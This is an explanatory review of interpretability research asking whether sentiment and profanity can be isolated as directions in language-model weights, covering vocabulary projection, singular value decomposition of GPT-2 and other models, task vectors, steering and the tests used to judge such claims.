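# Sentiment and profanity directions in language models: can positive, negative and profane vocabulary be isolated in the weights?

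## What it means for a group of words to be a direction in a model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It turns every word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and transforms that vector step by step using its weights, which are large tables of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, have found that some of these weights correspond to recognisable groups of words. When they translate one set of weights back into vocabulary, they may get a list of compliments, while another set may give complaints or swear words.

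A sentiment direction is a line through the model's space of vectors, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. A profanity direction would separate swearing from clean language in the same way. Researchers have to test whether a model contains such lines as separate parts, and whether they can use one to change the model's tone without changing anything else. The results depend heavily on how they define "direction", "sentiment" and "profanity".

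### From text to a score for every token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Much of this research uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version represents each one with a vector of 768 numbers.

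*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running total, held at each token position in a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions. Each attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, mixes the vectors from those positions using those weights, passes the mixture through its own matrices and adds the result to the stream. In "not good", this can carry information about "not" to the position of "good".

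The other part is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which treats each position separately. Every neuron in it has two vectors of weights, an input vector k and a value vector v. The neuron multiplies the stream x by k to get a single number, passes that number through a simple non-linear function f, and adds v to the stream in that amount:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The value vector never changes after training. Only the amount changes with the text.

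After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream x into a score for every token. The matrix has one row of weights w_t for each token t, and the token's score is the dot product w_t · x. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. A feature could just as well lie along a direction that involves all 768 numbers, which is why people look for directions.

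### Turning a direction back into words

A direction d is a vector of length one in the residual stream. The dot product x · d measures how far an activation x (the vector that the model computes for a particular text) extends along d, and researchers interpret this number as the strength of a feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, where a large dot product means that the model represents the input as mainly about the bridge.

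Vocabulary projection shows which words belong to a direction d by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The score of token t is w_t · x, so adding αd to the stream just before the unembedding changes that score by α(w_t · d). Sorting all tokens by w_t · d puts the words that d promotes at the top and the words it suppresses at the bottom. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extends the method to all the attention and MLP weights of GPT-2, keeping only the top few tokens each time because a sorted list of 50,000 is too long to read.

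Dar and colleagues ignore biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer. Their method also requires a model whose last step is a plain matrix, as in the GPT family; BERT and T5 have a small non-linear network there. For weights that take input from the stream, the algebra strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. They use its transpose instead because, with the usual inverse, the top few tokens represented the whole vector badly.

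A larger limitation is that vocabulary projection shows only a vector's direct effect on the output. A vector that layer 3 adds to the residual stream passes through every later layer, and those layers may respond to it in ways the word list does not reflect.

An MLP neuron supplies a ready-made direction in its value vector. For a whole matrix, researchers often use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix M into a sum:

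M = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term measures an input x along the input direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength sᵢ, and writes that amount along the output direction uᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The terms are ranked by strength. If M writes into the residual stream, one projects uᵢ onto the vocabulary; if M reads from the stream, one projects vᵢ. In GPT-2, this method produces many lists with a recognisable theme.

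Several properties of SVD affect how to interpret such a list. The sign is arbitrary (flipping uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves M unchanged), so both ends of a list are worth reading. When two strengths are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the two directions within the plane they span, so only the plane is well defined. A large sᵢ means that the matrix would act strongly on an input along vᵢ, but real text may never produce such an input. SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even if the concepts of interest are not perpendicular.

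### A toy vocabulary with three coordinates

Suppose a model had a residual stream of only three numbers and a vocabulary of four words, with these rows in its unembedding matrix:

| Word | Axis 1 (sentiment) | Axis 2 (profanity) | Axis 3 (everything else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| awful | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| damn | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first column gives each word's projection on the sentiment axis: 0.9 for "wonderful", −0.8 for "awful", −0.5 for "damn" and 0 for "table". On the profanity axis, "damn" scores highest at 0.8, followed by "awful" at 0.2 and "wonderful" at 0.1. The negative end of the sentiment axis contains a swear word even though the two axes are perfectly separate, so finding "damn" among negative words is poor evidence that a model fails to separate negative sentiment from profanity.

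Setting every first coordinate to zero deletes the sentiment axis. "Wonderful" becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2) and "awful" becomes (0, 0.2, 0.2), so the two are almost identical. "Damn" becomes (0, 0.8, 0.1) and keeps its full profanity score. In this model, sentiment can be removed without changing profanity at all.

This example works cleanly because its axes are labelled. In a real model, a researcher has to estimate them, and the estimate depends on the examples. If the researcher uses the difference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the sentiment direction, removing it from "damn" lowers that word's profanity score only from 0.80 to 0.77. If "damn" replaces "awful" as the negative example, removing the new direction lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.44. The second estimate includes profanity as well as sentiment because its only negative example is a swear word.

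SVD does no better here. The strongest singular direction of the table is about (0.93, −0.37, −0.05), which gives "wonderful" 0.79, "awful" −0.83, "damn" −0.76 and the word "table" roughly zero. The model represents bad and rude words differently, but this direction gives them similar scores. Someone reading only those scores would probably label the direction "nice words against nasty words" and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't separate bad from rude.

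### Three things that people call a direction in the weights

The phrase "a direction in the weights" can refer to three different objects, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the most literal sense, a direction is a residual-stream vector that some weight matrix reads or writes, such as the value vector of an MLP neuron or a singular vector of an attention head. Anyone with the model file can compute it without running the model on any text, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it processes ordinary text.

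A researcher can also find a direction from activations, by running the model on labelled text, recording the residual stream, and looking for the direction that best separates the labels. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) obtains sentiment directions this way by several methods, and calls the projection of the residual stream onto such a direction its "sentiment activation". The direction is in the same space as a value vector, and the weights produce the activations it summarises, but it need not match any single row, column or singular vector of a weight matrix. It also depends on which sentences the researcher chose.

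The search for such lines is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak version covers only some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version cannot be refuted, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict a claim about "some" features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, which differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for every such claim. By that standard, "language models have a sentiment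 direction" is too vague, and a more suitable claim would be "a line in layer 6 of this model separates positive from negative film reviews".

The third object belongs to a much larger space. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, take a model's weights after extra training on some task and subtract the weights from before:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

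They call the difference τ a task vector. It has one coordinate for every weight in the model, around 124 million for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 768 for a direction in that model's residual stream. Adding λτ to the original weights moves the model towards the task, and subtracting it moves the model away. In a sense, a task vector from training on toxic comments is a "toxicity direction", but one cannot directly project an activation onto it or multiply it by the unembedding matrix.

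Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews by sentiment, projected the changes in individual weight vectors onto the vocabulary, and found words typical of opinions about films. A difference in parameters can therefore contain residual-stream directions that are readable as words. Changing weights is still a different operation from shifting activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a layer changes only what the layer adds to the stream, while a shift applied after the layer acts on both the existing stream and that addition. In general, neither operation can reproduce everything the other does.

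### What counts as sentiment, and what counts as profanity

The toy model gave "damn" a single sentiment score of −0.5, but someone who calls a soup "damn good" is praising it. The labels cause at least as much confusion as the geometry, so they should be used carefully.

Sentiment here means the positive or negative evaluation that a text expresses. Valence is the pleasantness of a word or a state, whether or not anyone is making an evaluation. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, notes that most work under that name tries to determine the valence of a text, while some aims instead at the writer's attitude to a target or the writer's emotional state. He also separates words that denote valence ("good", "terrible") from words that are only strongly associated with it ("party", "death"). This distinction matters for word lists because a cluster of "death", "war" and "famine" has low valence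 throughout but may well represent a topic rather than an evaluation.

Emotions are finer categories than sentiment or profanity. Psychologists since Osgood in the 1950s have found that ratings of words vary mainly along valence (how pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (how active or calm) and dominance (how powerful or weak). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant but differ greatly in arousal. Joy and sadness differ in both valence and arousal, so a direction that separates them might follow arousal as much as valence.

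Profanity is taboo vocabulary, whatever the speaker's attitude. In *Taboo language across the globe*, Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked 1,046 people in 17 countries to write down every taboo word they could think of, then had other participants rate the words. They note that swear words hardly ever carry their literal meaning. People use them to insult, but also to add emphasis, relieve pain, bond with a group or get a laugh. Some words also had different ratings for tabooness and offensiveness, and "sex" had one of the largest gaps. In *Dutch taboo norms*, which covers 672 words, words rated more taboo tended to be rated more insulting, but sexual terms such as "orgasm" were taboo and rarely insulting.

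Most experiments on "profanity" actually measure toxicity, the label that classifiers trained on human judgements give to rude, hateful or threatening text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) distinguishes slurs that refer to a person's identity from swear words that do not, and observes that people can mistake harmless uses of either for toxicity.

These sentences show how far the labels can part company:

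| Sentence | Sentiment | Swear word? | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| This soup is damn good. | positive | yes | the swear word strengthens the praise |
| I regret to inform you that your application has failed. | negative | no | the bad news is entirely polite |
| He swore at the referee for ten minutes. | unclear | no | the sentence reports swearing without containing any |
| The war has created a refugee crisis. | unclear | no | the event is terrible, but a newsreader may be speaking |
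| People like you don't belong here. | negative | no | hostile without any profanity |

The refugee sentence adapts one of Mohammad's examples. Another of his examples, about yet another Monday and another week of hard work, conveys frustration without any overtly negative word. Researchers need sentences like these to distinguish a sentiment direction from a list of unpleasant words, or a profanity direction from a detector of hostility. A collection of angry and friendly comments is not enough, because all the labels in it are correlated.

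The choice of label can determine whether a search finds a direction. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, were only 62 to 75 percent accurate when the labels were black and white discs, but 99 percent accurate when the labels were "my disc" and "your disc". A failed search for profanity might therefore mean that the model has no such feature, or that it groups words by something related, such as informality or insult.

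### Four tests of "isolated"

Calling a sentiment or profanity direction isolated involves claims about its coherence, prediction, effect and selectivity. It helps to check these separately.

The coherence test is whether the words at the ends of the list belong together. Ideally, the judge does not know what the list is supposed to contain and also sees lists from random directions, because people readily find themes even in unrelated words. This test is the easiest to run and the weakest. A direction can fail it and still affect the model's output if it acts through later layers and not directly on the unembedding.

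The prediction test is whether the projection separates text with the property from text without it, using text that played no part in finding the direction and is preferably of another kind. Accuracy can drop sharply when the test set changes. Lee and colleagues mention that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" with 75 percent accuracy on one benchmark and below 30 percent on a larger one.

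A direction that predicts a feature well may still play no role in the model's output, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) treats as the central worry about probes. The test of effect therefore changes the value along the direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The same test must be run with a random direction of the same size, because any large enough disturbance changes behaviour somehow. A direction that passes would be useful in practice because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, if one direction encodes a feature, adding or subtracting it gives a direct way to influence what the model generates.

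Selectivity is the degree to which an intervention leaves everything else unchanged. Removing negativity, for example, should not affect the model's grammar, facts or swearing. Canby and colleagues tested six ways of altering one property inside BERT, an older Google model, and found that the more thoroughly a method changed the target property, the more it tended to disturb another that should have stayed the same. No method was reliable in every layer. They studied grammatical properties (singular and plural nouns), so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to sentiment, but the trade-off probably does. An intervention therefore has to pass tests of both effect and selectivity at the same strength, since one that does nothing is perfectly selective.

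Ilharco and colleagues found the opposite failure when they tried to make GPT-2 Large produce less toxic text. One of their comparison methods trained the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 percent to zero, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, so the model no longer produced language. Subtracting a task vector reduced toxic outputs to 0.8 percent with perplexity at 16.9, while subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither number.

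Even that result depends on the measure used. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a coarse measure, and *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting a whole toxicity vector lowers performance on general knowledge and reasoning tasks.

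## Reading word clusters from the weights alone

The way to look for a sentiment or profanity direction that takes the least compute is to read the weights without running the model. The researcher doesn't need to assemble a set of angry and friendly comments, so a bad choice of comments can't spoil the result. However, the researcher can't choose which directions the calculation produces, and somebody then has to decide what the words listed for each direction have in common. Sentiment and profanity appear in these lists far less often than politics, places or punctuation.

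### Word lists from single neurons

Dar and colleagues worked mostly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. They projected each MLP neuron's input and value vectors to compare the words the neuron responds to with the words it promotes. Some neurons had matching lists, on subjects such as media or months. But only about 5 percent of neurons have two lists of 100 tokens that overlap by at least 15 percent, and the examples all come from this group.

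Their stronger evidence comes from two tests that don't require a person to judge whether a word list has a theme. In the first, they took two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points and compared the weights layer by layer. The raw weights showed no correspondence, but after projection onto the vocabulary, each layer of one copy tended to match the same layer of the other. In the second, they ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and found that the most active weight vectors in a layer shared more top words with that layer's output than with an output picked at random. So the word lists reflect, at least in part, how the model works.

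Dar and colleagues looked at how fine-tuning changed the weights of the smallest GPT-2. They found film-opinion words, such as "amazing" and "masterpiece", in the changes to the query, key and value matrices of attention and to the MLP input vectors. They found no such words in the changes to the MLP value vectors or the attention output matrix, which write to the residual stream. This is roughly what one would expect, because a classifier has to recognise praise but not produce it. A cluster of praise words in a weight matrix may therefore help a model detect praise without helping it produce any.

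They also tried to pass sentiment from one model to another by translating GPT-2 medium's activations through vocabulary space and feeding them into the smaller model's fine-tuned layers. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70 percent accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50 percent. The other eight did not clearly beat guessing.

### The singular vectors of GPT-2

Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried the neuron-by-neuron code and thought the published examples were cherry-picked, because most neurons gave word lists with several unrelated themes or no theme. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022), they projected singular vectors onto the vocabulary instead of neurons. They reasoned that a model with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons, and that the directions along which a matrix acts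 most strongly are a sensible place to look for concepts.

Millidge and Black decomposed three kinds of matrix. Each attention head has an OV matrix, the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes to one position when it attends to another. Each MLP has an input matrix, which holds the neurons' input vectors, and an output matrix, which holds their value vectors. From each decomposition they took the singular vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream and projected them onto the vocabulary. The method failed on the matrices that determine where a head attends. Millidge and Black suspect that those matrices mostly do syntactic work that isn't tied to particular words, such as finding the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

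In GPT-2 medium, head 10 of layer 22 seemed to deal with reading and writing. Its first singular vector gave a list of very common words. The second concerned writing, the third and fourth recording, the fifth and sixth newspapers and reading, and the seventh social media. Head 5 of layer 19 covered law, with separate vectors for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Head 3 of layer 22 had vectors for cold, for rain, for killing and the undead, and for dogs, but no overall theme. The MLP matrices mixed subjects more than the heads did, probably because a layer has many heads and only one MLP.

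Nearly all of these clusters are topics. A list of words about killing has an unpleasant subject, as the word "famine" does, but the words don't express a judgment. Millidge and Black don't describe any cluster of compliments, complaints or swear words. They released a searchable file of GPT-3's labels for the MLP vectors, so anyone could count the labels that concern tone, but they don't report a count.

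### How many of the lists make sense

To find out how common readable vectors are, Millidge and Black labelled 960 by hand, the first 40 from the input matrix of each of the 24 MLPs. This took about six hours, or some 22 seconds per vector. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 percent of the tokens in its list fitted one theme. They rejected lists with two clear themes and most vague lists. The share of interpretable vectors rose almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Within a matrix, the first vector was usually unreadable, the next ones were the most readable, and readability fell again further down.

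They then used the instruction-following version of GPT-3 to judge the lists. They presented the lists as a verbal aptitude test and asked what most of the words had in common. Because GPT-3 tended to name themes that weren't there, they then showed it the list with its own answer and asked whether the answer was right. A vector counted only if it passed both checks. Across the first 30 vectors of the MLP matrices in the small, medium and large GPT-2, about 70 to 80 percent passed. The share often rose from 40 or 50 percent in the early layers to 80 or 90 percent in the later ones.

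That figure warrants caution. By GPT-3's labels, vectors near rank 30 were about as readable as those near the top, whereas by the hand labels readability clearly declined with rank. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. They had no correct answers to check against, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's interpretation to their own. They also suspect that GPT-3 reported themes too readily, even with the second prompt.

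The worked examples in the prompts show that the labels are unreliable. One list contains "balloons", "Wind", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA" (the American aviation regulator), and the prompt accepts "no shared semantic meaning" as the right answer, although flight is an obvious candidate. Another includes "lost", "feared", "forgotten", "hopeless" and "darkest", and the accepted answer is that most of the words are verbs, though "hopeless" and "darkest" are not. The words in that list share a theme of loss and gloom, which makes it the closest to a sentiment cluster in the study, but anyone searching the labels for sentiment would miss it. GPT-3 learns from such examples what kind of answer to give, so it may well have mislabelled other gloomy lists in the same way.

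As a control, Millidge and Black ran the procedure on matrices of random numbers and found no themes. This shows that multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix isn't enough to make it look meaningful. It doesn't show whether singular vectors are more meaningful than other directions in the same part of the space. A stricter control would take the leading singular vectors of a trained matrix, rotate them at random among themselves, and have someone label the word lists from both sets without knowing which was which. If the lists from the rotated vectors were just as coherent, the themes would belong to the subspace these vectors span rather than to the individual singular vectors.

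### Deleting one singular vector

Millidge and Black also tested whether a readable vector affects the output. They deleted one vector by subtracting its term from the matrix:

M̂ = M − sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

They chose a vector in head 3 of layer 22 whose top words were about fire, and gave GPT-2 a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other vectors in the same head. Deleting the vector for ice raised the log-probability of "fire", as expected if that vector had been pushing the output away from "fire".

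Millidge and Black's clearest example of opposites at the two ends of one axis was fire and ice. They suggest that pairing opposites this way uses a direction efficiently, because a text rarely needs both. More often, the two ends held different aspects of one topic, such as hearing and listening. A sentiment axis would have to be like the fire and ice axis, with positive words at one end and negative words at the other.

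The deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Many layers seem to do similar work, so when one head stops promoting a word, others still promote it. Millidge and Black concluded that a useful edit would have to combine many deletions. Their demonstration covers only one word in one head, and the vectors they compared differ in strength, so part of the larger effect could come from a larger deletion. If GPT-2 spreads "fire" over many components, it probably spreads praise and swearing at least as widely.

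### Attempts to repeat and extend the method

TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, includes a reimplementation of the method. Its documentation, *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, warns that results differ between devices because of numerical instability, and that the library's default settings don't replicate the original post very well. Presumably those settings rescale the weights when the model loads. The documentation for the underlying function, PyTorch's *torch.linalg.svd*, also warns that different hardware and software may return different singular vectors for the same matrix. A word list that changes with such details is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the model, though this doesn't make the 2022 lists wrong.

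Other researchers have extended the idea without looking for tone. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decompose the value-output matrices of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and use a dedicated algorithm to explain each singular vector. *Beyond Components* covers language models and reports that a single head or MLP contains several independent computations along different singular directions. Its tests include a standard task in which the model must identify who receives something in a sentence. This supports the view that singular vectors can matter to a model's behaviour, but it provides no evidence about sentiment or swearing.

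Output vectors may also be harder to read than input vectors. In GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found fewer clear lists in the MLP output matrices than in the input matrices, although their sweep over all three model sizes showed no general difference. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick went neuron by neuron through the smallest GPT-2 model and found that many input vectors resembled groups of related words, while far fewer output vectors were readable. This is a problem for anyone trying to control tone, because the output vectors push the model towards particular words.

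### Decomposing the unembedding matrix itself

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies SVD only to the unembedding matrix W of three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the decomposition W = USVᵀ, each column of U holds one number for every token. Because W vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ, sorting the tokens by their values in column i gives the same list as projecting the input direction vᵢ onto the vocabulary.

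The code takes five lines. It computes the decomposition, picks the tokens with the highest values in each column, and converts them back to text. Miyashita does this for the first 30 columns of each matrix, with 20 tokens per column, and scores each list by how closely its tokens' rows point in the same direction:

VCS(i) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ cos(w_a, w_b), summed over all pairs a < b

Here k is the number of tokens in the list and w_a is the unembedding row of token a. With 20 tokens, this Vocabulary Cluster Score averages 190 cosine similarities. A score near 1 means the model gives the listed tokens relatively similar logits in any context.

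| Model | Largest singular value | Second largest | Mean cluster score | Highest-scoring list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 0.14 | punctuation and words like "the" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 0.39 | English in old spelling, such as "myſelf" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 0.25 | Korean script |

The last column suggests that the tightest clusters follow spelling and script more than meaning. Many of the other lists do too. GPT-OSS has a vector of capitalised technical words ("VALID", "RESULT"), another of tokens that begin with an underscore, and another of unrelated plural nouns ("pizzas", "laptops"). Gemma has a vector of French plural adjectives.

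Of the published lists, Gemma's vector 14 comes closest to tone. It contains "Ironically", "needlessly", "unduly", "inevitably" and the French for "unfortunately". These words convey a writer's attitude, and Miyashita describes them as adverbs of evidential stance. But the list also contains "ideally", so the vector groups favourable and unfavourable comments together.

The cluster score has no baseline. If all rows of the matrix share a component that makes up half of each row's squared length, two unrelated tokens will have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Gemma's higher average could therefore reflect a larger shared component rather than better clusters. Miyashita decomposes the matrix without first subtracting the average row, and the very large first singular value in Gemma and Qwen is probably mostly that average. Adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the probabilities,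 so a strong direction of this kind may have little influence on which word the model picks.

The score also cannot separate swearing from negativity. In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, "awful" and "damn" have a cosine similarity of 0.72, so a list of just those two words would look highly coherent.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Miyashita's summary table gives Qwen a maximum of 0.64, but the accompanying text lists two vectors at 0.66. For the leading vector of GPT-OSS, the main text gives 0.30 and the appendix gives 0.41. The appendix shows 15 tokens per list, which may explain that difference.

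### The withheld words in Qwen

Miyashita claims that several of Qwen's singular vectors contain vocabulary which is "ethically inappropriate for direct publication", both in the base model and in the version trained further as an assistant. Miyashita found no such vectors in Gemma or GPT-OSS. The paper leaves out the words, and other researchers have to ask for them. They could be swear words, slurs, sexual terms, gambling advertisements, or, as Miyashita also suggests, words that are offensive in one country and ordinary in another. The finding as published therefore cannot count as evidence of a profanity direction.

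These lists score below 0.20 on Miyashita's own measure, so they are not tight clusters, and the paper describes them as spanning unrelated subjects. A few offensive tokens could appear in such lists by chance. Thirty lists of 20 tokens have 600 places, and Qwen's vocabulary has 151,936 entries. If 300 of those entries were offensive, about one would be expected to appear by chance across all thirty lists. Miyashita doesn't report how many offensive tokens each list contains, so readers can't compare the result with chance.

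The vectors survive training as an assistant. In Gemma, that training left the unembedding matrix almost unchanged, and cluster scores changed by less than 0.003. A model can still learn to avoid a word by changing what its earlier layers write to the residual stream, while the word's row in the unembedding matrix stays the same. Preference training, for instance, could make a model more polite without removing any vocabulary.

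For Qwen, Miyashita reports that this training "remapped" some vectors. The list for the second vector contained brackets in the base model and words from several languages in the assistant version. A simpler possible explanation is that the vector's sign, which is arbitrary, flipped between the two decompositions. The five-line code prints only the highest values in each column, so after a flip it would print the opposite end of the same axis, and the list would look completely new. Miyashita does not test for this. An easy check is the absolute value of the dot product of the old and new vectors, which would be near 1 if the axis had not changed.

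The same shortcut omits half of the lists. A sentiment axis with compliments at one end and insults at the other would appear in the output as only compliments or only insults, depending on an arbitrary sign. Sorting each column in both directions would fix this with one more line of code.

### Why a readable list may not be a feature

Suppose a matrix writes swear words along one direction with strength 10.1 and gloomy words along a perpendicular direction with strength 9.9. SVD separates them into two lists. If a little more training, or a different way of loading the model, then adds a cross-term of 0.2 between the two directions, both ways (2 percent of their strength), the singular vectors turn by about 32 degrees, and each list mixes swear words with gloomy ones. If the strengths had been 10 and 5, the same cross-term would have turned the vectors by about 2 degrees.

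Real matrices often have singular values that close together. In Qwen's unembedding matrix, the second through twentieth values fall from 22.88 to 14.31, an average drop of under 3 percent per step. In GPT-OSS, the gaps near the twentieth vector are below 2 percent. One reader raised this problem with Millidge and Black, who replied that the values in their attention heads were reasonably well spaced and that mixing was probably not the cause of their results. The objection is stronger for Miyashita's lists, especially where Miyashita compares two versions of a model vector by vector.

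SVD can also find only a limited number of features. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium has rank 64, so it yields at most 64 directions, all perpendicular. If the model stores more than 64 concepts in overlapping directions, SVD cannot list them all. Millidge and Black accept this, and think a singular vector may then represent an average of several related directions. An average might be enough to find swearing in general, if swear words lie close together, but it would not separate swear words from slurs.

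The strongest directions tend to reflect word frequency. Millidge and Black found that the two ends of a first singular vector were almost always the most and least frequent tokens. McCormick also found lists of very common or very rare tokens for single neurons in GPT-2, and hid them while admitting that some might be meaningful. In image models, Brown reports that the top singular direction is also less interpretable than the rest, and in one network tended to encode something like fur or hair. Profanity could easily be confused with a frequency effect, since many swear words are rare in edited text and common in online comments.

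*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama with those of random matrices, and checked which singular vectors align with the main directions of variation in real activations. In the MLP input matrix of one BERT layer, the strongest vectors aligned well, which suggests that ordinary text uses the directions that Millidge and Black read. The weakest vectors also aligned, while those in the middle aligned much less. Removing the small singular values was particularly damaging after fine-tuning. Some of what a model learns about tone late in training could therefore sit far down the ranking, where Millidge and Black found the lists unreadable, and reading only the top would miss it.

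SVD also finds topics where there is no neural network. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique from information retrieval, counts how often each word occurs in each document and applies SVD to the table of counts. The resulting dimensions often have recognisable themes, and a commenter on Millidge and Black's post recalled that the two ends of a dimension are sometimes opposites. The commenter suggested that either readable singular vectors are weak evidence that a model processes meaning, or much of what people call processing meaning is simple word association. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) lends some support to the second view by deriving transformer weights as combinations of simple statistics of the training text, such as which token follows which and which tokens are interchangeable.

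### Good and bad in the embedding matrix

Word association would also explain why tone is so scarce in the lists. "Superb" and "dreadful" appear in the same reviews, next to the same nouns, so a method that relies on shared contexts tends to group them together. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) sorted the whole-word tokens of several models into 40 clusters each. It reports that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can share a cluster because they share a subject, and differ along a polarity axis inside it. The researchers had to start from known pairs of opposites and analyse the differences between them to find that axis.

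One report describes a sentiment axis found without such help. In a forum comment, CRG describes taking the singular vectors of the embedding matrix of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. CRG reports that the strongest followed token frequency, and that others included an axis from religion to technology and another from positive to negative valence. The comment includes no word lists, ranking or test on text. GPT-J also has separate matrices for embedding input words and for scoring possible next words, so an axis in the first may not exist in the second.

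The evidence is better when people choose the scales. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), researchers built 28 directions in the embeddings of Google's Gemma models, each from a pair of opposites such as bad–good or bland–savory. They projected the vocabulary onto all 28 and looked for the combinations, or components, that accounted for most of the variation. The first component was evaluation in all three sizes of Gemma, with bad–good contributing most, and also in human ratings of 301 words on the same scales. The second was potency in the human ratings but closer to vibrancy in Gemma, with words like "plain" and "slow" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other.

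So the embeddings contain information about good and bad. How dominant it looks depends on the word pairs chosen as scales. If most pairs have a pleasant and an unpleasant member, the first component will almost inevitably separate good from bad. The published lists from GPT-2, Gemma and GPT-OSS show no comparable axis for profanity. Swear words do fill whole lists when researchers first use labelled text to select the vectors most associated with toxicity, then apply SVD only to those vectors.

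## Searching the weights with labelled text

Researchers looking for swearing in a model's weights have mostly searched the MLP layers, where a neuron can be read as a list of the words it makes more likely. Labelled text helps them choose which of the many thousands of neurons to read. Most of this work is about toxicity, so evidence on profanity has to be drawn from the details of those studies.

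### What a single neuron does to the next word

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, work out the effect of one term in that sum. If a neuron with value vector v has activation m, and one reads the next word straight from the stream, the probability of token t becomes proportional to:

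exp(w_t · x) · exp(m (w_t · v))

The first factor comes from the existing stream x and the second from the neuron. Suppose w_t · v is 2 for "coffee" and 0 for "table". The neuron then multiplies the probability of "coffee" relative to "table" by 2.7 when m = 0.5 and by about 400 when m = 3.

In GPT-2, m can be large and positive but never falls below about −0.17. A neuron can therefore strongly promote the words at the top of its list, but only weakly promote those at the bottom. This limit doesn't matter for profanity, which has no natural opposite. A sentiment axis running from praise to complaints would need at least two neurons to promote both ends strongly.

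Geva and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of the smallest GPT-2 to find out how many were readable. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens of each vector and marked any pattern shared by at least four of them, which took 8.5 minutes per vector on average. About 37 percent of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16 percent for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For patterns of meaning rather than grammar, the figures were 25 percent for the model's vectors and 4 percent for the random ones. One vector promoted words for food and drink, and another promoted words like "which" and "whose". In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 55 percent of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 23 percent for random vectors.

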